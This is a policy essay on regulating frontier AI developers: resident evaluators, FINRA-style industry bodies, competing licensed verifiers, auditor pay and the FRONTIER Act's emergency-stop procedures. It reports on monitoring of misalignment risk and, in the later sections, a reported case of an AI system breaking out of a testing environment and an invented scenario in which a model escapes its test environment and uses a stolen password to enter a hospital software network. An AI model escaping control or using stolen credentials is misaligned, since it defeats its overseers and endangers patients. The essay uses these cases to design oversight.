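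Even so, supervision would not have to reduce risk by much to be worthwhile. Spending $100 million a year to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is justified if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 1 in 10,000. Delayed releases could easily cost more than supervisors' salaries. If five developers each released three models a year, and supervisors delayed every release at a cost to society of $50 million each, the total would be $750 million. A legislature worried about the expense of supervision should look mainly at how often officials can stop a release and for how long.

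Hiring the staff may also be harder than funding them. A hundred experts would be a large share of all those who understand frontier models, can pass a security check and will work for the government. The agency would probably have to start with smaller teams and assign its best people to security and internal use, where other regulatory tools are weakest.

### Outsiders already inside the developers

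In the fall of 2026, two developers gave outside assessors access though no law required it. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

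OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner, who can order a correction but usually cannot tell the public about it. METR can publish its findings but has no power to make a company act on them. Its access also depends on the company's agreement, and the companies that most need watching are the least likely to agree. The SAFE AI Act's draft would address this by putting government evaluators inside developers, while other proposals would rely on private organizations that the government approves.

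METR's work already gives some idea of what access can achieve. On October 20 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

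Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. That is the strongest argument for letting outsiders see confidential material, because someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But even with better access, METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk from the models.

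A bank supervisor who reached the same conclusion could have sent Anthropic a confidential notice with a deadline for improving its monitoring, then returned to check. METR had to rely on persuasion and publicity, and the public could not see the examples that had changed METR's mind.

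## Giving the work to an industry body or private verifiers

Lawmakers could require developers to act on findings like METR's. They would then have to decide whether government staff, an industry-run organization, or government-licensed private firms should do the examining.

One reason to use a private body is that it can pay more than the government. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, while most federal civil servants can earn at most about $200,000. People who have recently built frontier models also know better where to look for faults. A private body can also change its tests without the public notice and comment that usually precede a federal rule and can take a year or more.

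Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom, but Thomas argues that in practice it never does. This slightly overstates the case, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises and pays its staff more than the ordinary federal scale allows. An AI agency with both powers still couldn't match the developers' salaries, but the gap would be smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

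Governments that delegate can rely on a single industry-funded self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's oversight. Or they can license several independent verifiers and let each developer choose one. Most American proposals for an industry body take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

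FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join and pay its fees. The board has 12 public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

When FINRA proposes a new rule, its staff draft the text, its board approves it, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide but can extend that to as many as 240. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

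FINRA enforces its own rules, while the SEC enforces the securities laws. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a system for supervising its brokers. FINRA brings the case against a firm that has no such system, and can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

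Expelling a broker has much the same effect as revoking its license, because few brokers can do business without being members. An AI body would have that power only if a statute made membership compulsory.

### How federal control grew

Congress originally gave the industry much more freedom. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor.

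Over time, gaps became clear in the private bodies' work, and in 1975 Congress made many more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change their rules and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute (2026) describes the result as the federalization of self-regulation, in which the private organization remains but the government increasingly decides what it does.

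The 1975 reforms did not end the problem. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many stocks on Nasdaq, the NASD's own market, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Sticking to quarters kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had not properly policed the dealers. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement and to bring more outsiders onto its board. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

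A legislature that sets up an industry body for AI should expect a similar tightening of oversight after the first serious failure. It would do better to give the supervising agency strong powers at the start than to wait, as Congress did from 1934 to 1975.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, and the idea gained influential supporters within a few months. In June Google published a framework with the same structure, which it called a FARO. Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, and hoped countries would eventually test their own developers' models and recognize one another's approvals.

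Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with an essay calling for a Frontier AI Standards Body, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for staff and computing. The body would design tests for cyber and biological threats together with government agencies and national laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Agreement among rivals makes a law easier to pass, but the companies may like the plan partly because they expect to influence the body.

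Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's copy of the report, says the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. It was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by inconsistent treatment. After the dispute over Fable, OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request. Bloomberg's sources did not say which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Thomas points out that the SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing private regulators, but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model can help build a weapon.

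In August the administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House was still deciding on its general approach and was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*. The proposed body kept some support. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among its backers, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended it in September on the grounds that federal rulemaking is slow. The same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

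The White House chose the voluntary Joint Commitment later that month. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. By early December the administration had a task force but had announced no industry body. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversaw FINRA when he ran the SEC. Stan reports that the outside auditors promised under the commitment have no deadline for finishing their work. They also have no common rulebook to audit against, which an industry body could have supplied.

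### Thomas's design

Thomas gives the most detailed account of how an AI body could work.

| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Two or three more independent than industry governors |
| Money | Mostly fees from members | A charge on computing providers |
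| New rules | The SEC must approve most of them | The supervising agency must approve all of them |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Extra tests and closer monitoring; the agency handles large fines and suspends models |
| Supervising agency | SEC | An enlarged federal AI testing center |

Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. The body's staff would examine data selection, training and post-release monitoring, and test models that a developer used only internally. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the body to sign off on an evaluation. A licensed officer who resisted pressure from an employer would have peers at other companies and a credential to take to the next job.

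The charge on computing would spread the cost beyond the developers, so no single developer could threaten the body's budget. If customers spent $200 billion a year on AI computing in the United States, a charge of 0.15 percent would raise $300 million, enough to pay for 300 people at $1 million each.

An industry body might write one adequate set of rules and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. This combines two existing powers. Federal energy regulators can order the private body for grid reliability to propose a standard, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules itself.

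All this needs an act of Congress. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards. A developer that did not want government contracts could still ignore the standards.

### Who controls the board

One objection is that developers would write lenient rules for themselves. Thomas replies that every form of regulation runs this risk, and that an industry body has unusual protections against it. Independent governors would hold the majority, and developers would want the body to examine their rivals, since some company would gain from the enforcement of almost any rule. The April proposal adds that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, which a formal public process would replace.

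The April version gave every member firm its own seat. By July, Thomas preferred that members elect the industry governors, to make it harder for one firm to push a rule that mainly hurt its competitors.

Under the July method, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board with five industry and seven independent governors, three industry votes could block any candidate. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry keep out a known critic. A statute could let the supervising agency fill any seat left empty for, say, 90 days.

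The small number of developers also weakens the argument about rivalry. A broker who helps discipline one of 3,000 competitors has little reason to fear retaliation. With five developers, each will soon judge the others and be judged by them, so they may all choose to be lenient. The Nasdaq dealers did something similar even though there were far more of them.

The supervising agency would therefore have to be strong. Thomas would build it from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since changed its name. In November, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the center is tiny, has no permanent leader, and no longer publishes its research.

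Thomas expects the private board to have the independence that federal agencies have lost since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could not fire its members. But an agency under the president's control would still have to approve every rule. The board could refuse to propose rules the White House wanted, and courts could review the agency's changes, but neither the board nor the courts could make a hostile agency approve a strict rule quickly.

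### How much power a private body can hold

American courts limit the government power Congress can give to private organizations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate others only if it remains subordinate to public officials. The more harm it can do to an unwilling company, the more closely officials have to control it.

FINRA ran into this limit with Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022 after finding that it had misused customers' money. FINRA then alleged that Alpine was still breaking the rules and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine this way before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court left FINRA in place and did not question most of its daily work, but an AI body that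 could bar a developer from releasing models would be using the kind of power that concerned the court.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Congress created in 2020 to set national rules on doping and track safety, faced a broader challenge. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down its rulemaking in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's proposed rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, which other appeals courts had upheld. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider. An AI statute should therefore let government officials change the rules and decide serious penalties themselves, since leaving either power to a private body has been grounds for a lawsuit.

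The Cato Institute argues that requiring officials to approve each rule, hear each appeal and review each exclusion would defeat the purpose of delegation, because it would create the delays that using a private body was supposed to avoid.

The strength of the argument depends on the review deadline. If an AI body needs two months to write a rule, a 45-day review brings the total to about three and a half months. The SEC's maximum of 240 days brings it to about ten months, long enough for a developer to have replaced its main model. A statute could set a short deadline, but officials who lack the staff to meet it may approve whatever the industry sends, and a court might then doubt that they were in charge.

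Delegation can keep much of its speed if different decisions follow different procedures. A private body could update its test questions every week and send officials the results, which would not be binding on anyone. If a test revealed a serious danger, officials could use their own emergency power to stop the model and hear the developer's appeal afterwards. Both Thomas and the Cato Institute would reserve the harshest measures for the government or make them subject to its review. Delegation then saves time on testing, where expertise matters most, but little on deciding whether to block a release.

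### Several specialized bodies

The Cato Institute proposes creating several smaller organizations instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The federal testing center would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. Each private body would answer to officials who already understood its subject, and none would be rule writer, investigator and judge at once.

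Dividing oversight among specialist bodies suits a model that does one job, such as designing proteins, because its developer could be held only to standards relevant to biology. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because that model would need to pass several reviews. If three bodies each wrongly fail 5 percent of safe models, independently of one another, about 14 percent of safe models will fail at least one review. More bodies also need more experts, who are already scarce.

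Some dangers don't fit any existing agency. A model that evades its developer's control is not mainly a health or computer security problem, and two bodies could each miss a danger that arises only when two abilities combine. The testing center would have to cover these cases itself or assign someone to look for them. The Cato Institute also concedes that developers might choose whichever body seemed easiest, and relies on the common minimum to limit this.

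### Verifiers that compete for customers

Some proposals make competition the central feature. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call theirs a regulatory market. It works in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model should not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. Private verifiers design tests and requirements to achieve that outcome, and the government licenses those whose methods seem good enough.
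3. Each developer must hire a licensed verifier and meet its requirements. A developer in good standing with its verifier is in good standing with the government.
4. The government keeps checking the verifiers, and suspends or revokes the license of one whose methods fail.

This differs from an ordinary performance requirement because the developer does not decide how to meet the government's goal, and from FINRA because a developer unhappy with slow or clumsy tests can switch to another verifier. Hadfield's main argument is that good tests for AI don't exist yet, and that competing verifiers could attract investment to develop such tests.

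Verifiers might go easy on developers to win business. Hadfield acknowledges this incentive, but replies that a verifier loses all its customers if it loses its license, and that the government can credibly threaten to revoke a license because other verifiers can take over those customers. Officials also need less technical knowledge to judge a verifier's results than to invent its methods.

That last point is much stronger for common harms than for rare ones. Officials can compare accident rates for self-driving cars under different verifiers. But if three verifiers of frontier models operated for twenty years without a biological attack, officials still might not know which one had the best tests. Competition also needs enough customers. Hadfield expects fewer verifiers than regulated companies, so few verifiers would compete if there are only five to ten frontier developers.

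*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private verifiers. The verifiers would publish standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for damages over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models.

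Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company for carrying the call. Ball fears that if AI developers could be sued for their users' crimes, juries without special knowledge would set the first safety standards for AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can train its model to refuse a criminal's request, while a phone company can't make its lines recognize fraud.

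To discourage lenient verifiers, Ball would remove protection from lawsuits for all of a verifier's customers if the verifier lost its license. An accident at one developer could then leave another developer unprotected because both had chosen the same lax verifier. This gives developers a reason to choose carefully, but if one verifier had certified half the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license and expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once.

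The offer attracts only developers that expect lawsuits to cost them more than certification. If certification costs $10 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $30 million a year in misuse cases will join. A developer will stay out if it expects courts to blame the criminal and leave it paying only $2 million. Joining also weakens a developer's financial incentive to take reasonable care, since it no longer pays for misuse that such care would have prevented.

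Ball suggests that lawmakers could give developers full protection only for smaller harms, for instance those below $500 million in property damage. Above that line, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would remove liability for ordinary harms, where it works better than it does for catastrophes. It would be safer to let developers use certification as evidence of care in any lawsuit, without making it decisive.

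### Who pays the assessor

Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Moody's gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its top rating between 2000 and 2007, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006, 83 percent later lost it.

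More competition may even have made ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, its older rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave companies higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

Hadfield's supporters can fairly reply that no official was testing the agencies' accuracy or threatening their licenses over it. But such a threat has to be large enough to outweigh the profit from leniency. Suppose a verifier earns the same profit from each of *n* developers, and would lose one of them by being strict. If it is lenient and officials catch it, it loses all *n*. Leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 1/*n*. A verifier with 50 customers therefore has reason to be strict if officials catch more than 2 percent of lenient decisions, but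 one with three customers has reason to be strict only if they catch more than a third.

Changing who pays auditors can help a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other staff to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

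Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of where the auditors' pay came from. A regulator copying the new system should therefore adopt all of the changes.

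For AI, a government office could collect fees from developers, assign the verifiers and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating a test of a model's hacking ability is about as practical as measuring a chimney's smoke again. Checking a verifier's opinion that a developer has a sound safety culture is much harder, so accuracy bonuses should depend only on repeatable results. Under the Joint Commitment, developers instead hire their own auditors, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would need similar safeguards.

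Random assignment also removes most of the competition that Hadfield and Ball value, since developers would no longer choose their verifiers. Verifiers could still compete for a larger share of assignments by finding faults that others missed, which would reward better tests without rewarding leniency.

### When rivals write the rules together

Developers that agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to test every model for an extra month might prevent an accident, but it would delay products that customers want. If courts found the agreement illegal, customers could claim three times their losses.

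This risk became concrete on September 18, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Publicly supporting the same policy is not in itself an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence, but a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails.

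Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination through the industry body. Ball notes that a verifier or government agency could pass safety research between companies, which would reduce their need to talk directly. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

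Stock exchanges show why the antitrust exception should be narrow. Members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed the commissions they charged customers until 1975. The Supreme Court held that year that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of commissions. An exception for AI could cover test methods, security practices and incident reports, but not prices, customers or hiring.

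Release dates are harder because delaying a model can protect a slower rival as well as the public. Congress could leave that decision to the supervising agency, which could order a delay after hearing from each developer separately. The developers would then not need to agree on a delay among themselves.

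## Putting the instruments together and checking that they work

An agency that can delay a release also needs to know which companies it oversees, what they must tell it, and when its orders expire. Lawmakers should make these decisions in order, because it is hard, for example, to write rules on internal testing before deciding whether they will bind five companies or five hundred. The sequence below runs from coverage to revision and uses the FRONTIER Act as an example. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July text on her House website shows in detail how the parts would work together.

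### Choosing the firms and the fixed duties

Lawmakers should begin with the harm they want to prevent and cover the firms that could cause it. The bill does this with its tests of computing power, revenue and spending. Regulating developers makes less sense if a few million dollars is enough to build a dangerous model, because hundreds of companies could then do it. It might then be more practical to regulate something an attacker would still need, such as made-to-order DNA.

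The next step is to write fixed rules for whatever lawmakers already understand. The bill fixes these duties:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time it is released, and reports critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.
- Large developers also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Every three months they send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.
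- Very large developers also hire a licensed verifier, which reports on them at least every six months.

The auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

Most of the technical content would come later, with an Under Secretary of Commerce given 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it relies on licensed verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. A technical requirement still belongs in a statute when it clearly works and is unlikely to become outdated. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights might qualify.

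The bill defines the standard that verifiers apply, but the standard is weak. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the standard would not require it. A better standard would require any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

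### What to publish and what to approve first

Before requiring developers to publish something, lawmakers should ask who would act on it. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers can use their test results if both ran similar tests. The bill requires developers to publish summaries in a machine-readable form, which makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't require developers to run the same tests. Developers may leave out trade secrets and security details if they explain the omission and send officials the full version.

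Incident reports would stay confidential. From 2028, Congress would receive yearly figures without the developers' names, so the hospital could not use them to find out whose model had escaped control. Secrecy is justified for details that would help an attacker, but it is harder to defend for the developer's name once the fault has been fixed.

Prior approval is most useful when officials can identify a decision in advance, nobody can easily undo it, and a test can show whether it is safe. Publishing a model's weights meets the first two conditions, and sometimes the third. If developers release 24 models a year, two of them with public weights, and each review costs society $50 million in delay, then reviewing every model costs $1.2 billion a year and reviewing only those two costs $100 million. A model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to withdraw, so officials can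 usually allow its release and monitor it afterwards. Requiring approval for every model would make sense if tests could detect the danger and serious harm was likely before anyone could withdraw the model.

The July bill requires large developers to register, which is a very light form of license, but it does not require approval for any model. These developers may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of their owners, offices and contacts and paying a fee. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

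### Watching between decisions

Supervision is for risks that can grow without any formal decision, for example, when engineers give an internal model more access to company systems. If a firm's risks change slowly, or arise almost entirely at release, a yearly audit is cheaper and less intrusive.

The bill's verifiers would have some of a bank supervisor's advantages. They could see unredacted records and speak to staff. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, they would have to tell officials within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

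But verifiers could not order a developer to fix anything. After a report, the developer has 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings and the verifier's opinion of the plan. The bill penalizes a developer for not responding, but not for responding with an inadequate plan. Regulations might fill this gap, but it would be safer for Congress to fill it.

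The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its adequate advice. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, as factories chose their auditors under the old system in Gujarat.

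People disagree about whether private firms should do this work. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors licensing them for much the same reason as Hadfield, that a paid market would help create the missing tests. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved firms, because a private market will take time to develop.

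The bill's timetable supports ARI's view. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, officials would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its license three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one. A developer that replaced its main model every six months would have released three new models by then. Government staff could do the verification during those 21 months, and what they learned would help them judge the private verifiers later.

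### Stopping a model and hearing the appeal

Officials need to be able to act in an emergency before they have complete evidence. They should give reasons for their orders, and the orders should expire unless the evidence holds up. Going to a judge first would be better if the danger is weeks away, or if stopping the model could hurt people, for example in a hospital that relies on it.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

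Congresswoman Houchin, a cosponsor of the bill, noted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The table follows an invented incident at Cedar, the very large developer from the earlier example of the bill's tiers.

| Day | What happens | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cedar finds that an unreleased model has left its test environment and used a stolen password to enter a hospital software company's network | Cedar has 72 hours to report |
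| 3 | Cedar reports the incident to the Under Secretary | This is the last day to report |
| 4 | The Under Secretary orders an extra assessment | The bill sets no deadline for the verifier's conclusion |
| 9 | The verifier concludes that copies still in use at Cedar could shut down hospital systems and kill hundreds of patients | The verifier has 72 hours to alert the Secretary |
| 12 | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary | This is the last day to refer it |
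| 13 | The Secretary suspends internal use of the model | The provisional order can last until day 58 |
| 18 | Cedar asks for a hearing | It had until day 23 |
| 48 | The Secretary rules against Cedar | This is the last day to rule, and the provisional order now expires on day 55 |
| 50 | The Secretary issues a final order | It can last until day 140 |
| 52 | Cedar sues in federal court in Washington | The court must set a schedule by day 62, and the order stays in force |
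| 80 | Cedar limits the model's network access and asks the Secretary to lift the order | The Secretary must answer by day 94 |
| 90 | The Secretary lifts the order | The Secretary must do so once Cedar meets the order's conditions |

The copies remain in use for nearly two weeks after Cedar discovers the break-in. The Secretary could have acted on day 3 without waiting for the verifier, but might have hesitated with only a short report from Cedar. The verifier's 72-hour deadline starts only when it reaches a conclusion, so it can investigate slowly without missing the deadline. Congress could require the verifier to give a preliminary opinion within three days of an incident report.

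Cedar had to report the incident even though nobody was hurt, because losing control of a model is enough to require a report. But the Secretary can order a model stopped only if there is an imminent risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the verifier had expected 20 deaths, the Secretary could not have used this power, and the bill has no milder order for such a case.

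The same incident at Alder, the developer in the lowest tier, might not reach the Secretary. Alder would have to report it, and the Under Secretary would have to read the report. But Alder would have no verifier with a duty to refer the case, and the Under Secretary could not order an extra assessment. A simple fix would be to require the Under Secretary to refer any report of an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, whatever the developer's size.

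Cedar also has to wait 37 days after the first order to challenge it in court, except on constitutional grounds. Until then, it can appeal only to the department that issued the order. The department has to share its evidence and bears the burden of proof, but the Secretary still makes the decision. The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models would have ended before this wait was over, though Anthropic would at least have received a written basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. Letting a judge check within a week whether a provisional order had any reasonable basis would protect developers without delaying the order.

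The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent another improvised use of export controls for that purpose. It might not stop an administration that gave a different reason, such as foreign access to a sensitive product.

The fine for violating an order could be $10 million per violation per day. Cedar's group has revenue of $200 billion over three years, or about $183 million a day, so the fine for one violation would be about 5 percent of daily revenue. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a willful violation.

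### Dates for revision

A law on frontier AI should set a deadline for officials to justify or change each important number in it. The bill requires them to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry. Longer intervals are reasonable for requirements that involve costly, lasting investments, such as secure data centers.

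Lawmakers can go further and make a provision expire. The bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have ended its override of state laws after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers who valued the override would have had a reason to help Congress write a lasting law. An expiry date is riskier for safety duties, because a developer that dislikes them only has to delay their renewal. Those duties should continue until Congress replaces them.

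### How the rival proposals differ

By December, lawmakers could choose among several versions of this combination.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What is fixed by rule | Who checks | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Frameworks, audits and incident deadlines | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
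| Trahan's revision, November | Developers of advanced AI | An evaluation system, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Federal government | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Frameworks, incident reports and government safety standards | Government evaluators inside developers | Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws remain |
| OpenAI's framework, June | Frontier developers | Severe-risk tests and comparable public reports | Third-party auditors | Agencies could refuse to buy it | Proposes a federal framework |
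| Anthropic's framework, June, as drafted in its bill | Frontier developers | Harm thresholds and 72-hour reports of imminent danger | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Federal government, above the harm thresholds | Some state laws overridden |

The SAFE AI Act's outline of November 19 promised frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues describe two ways in which the draft that followed goes further than the other proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the hospital software company could seek compensation from Cedar. It would also let the federal testing center limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A growth limit would be hard to enforce because regulators have no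 agreed measure of capability. The draft also allows limits on inputs such as computing power, which officials could check more easily.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points to resources that only the government has, including classified intelligence and weapons expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, objects that OpenAI presents its requirements as a list when they have to be met in order. The severe-risk tests, comparable reports, audits and purchasing rules all depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The objection applies to every proposal in the table, though less to a regime that lets officials restrict a model after an incident.

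In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Anthropic told reporters that the bill represented the framework it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

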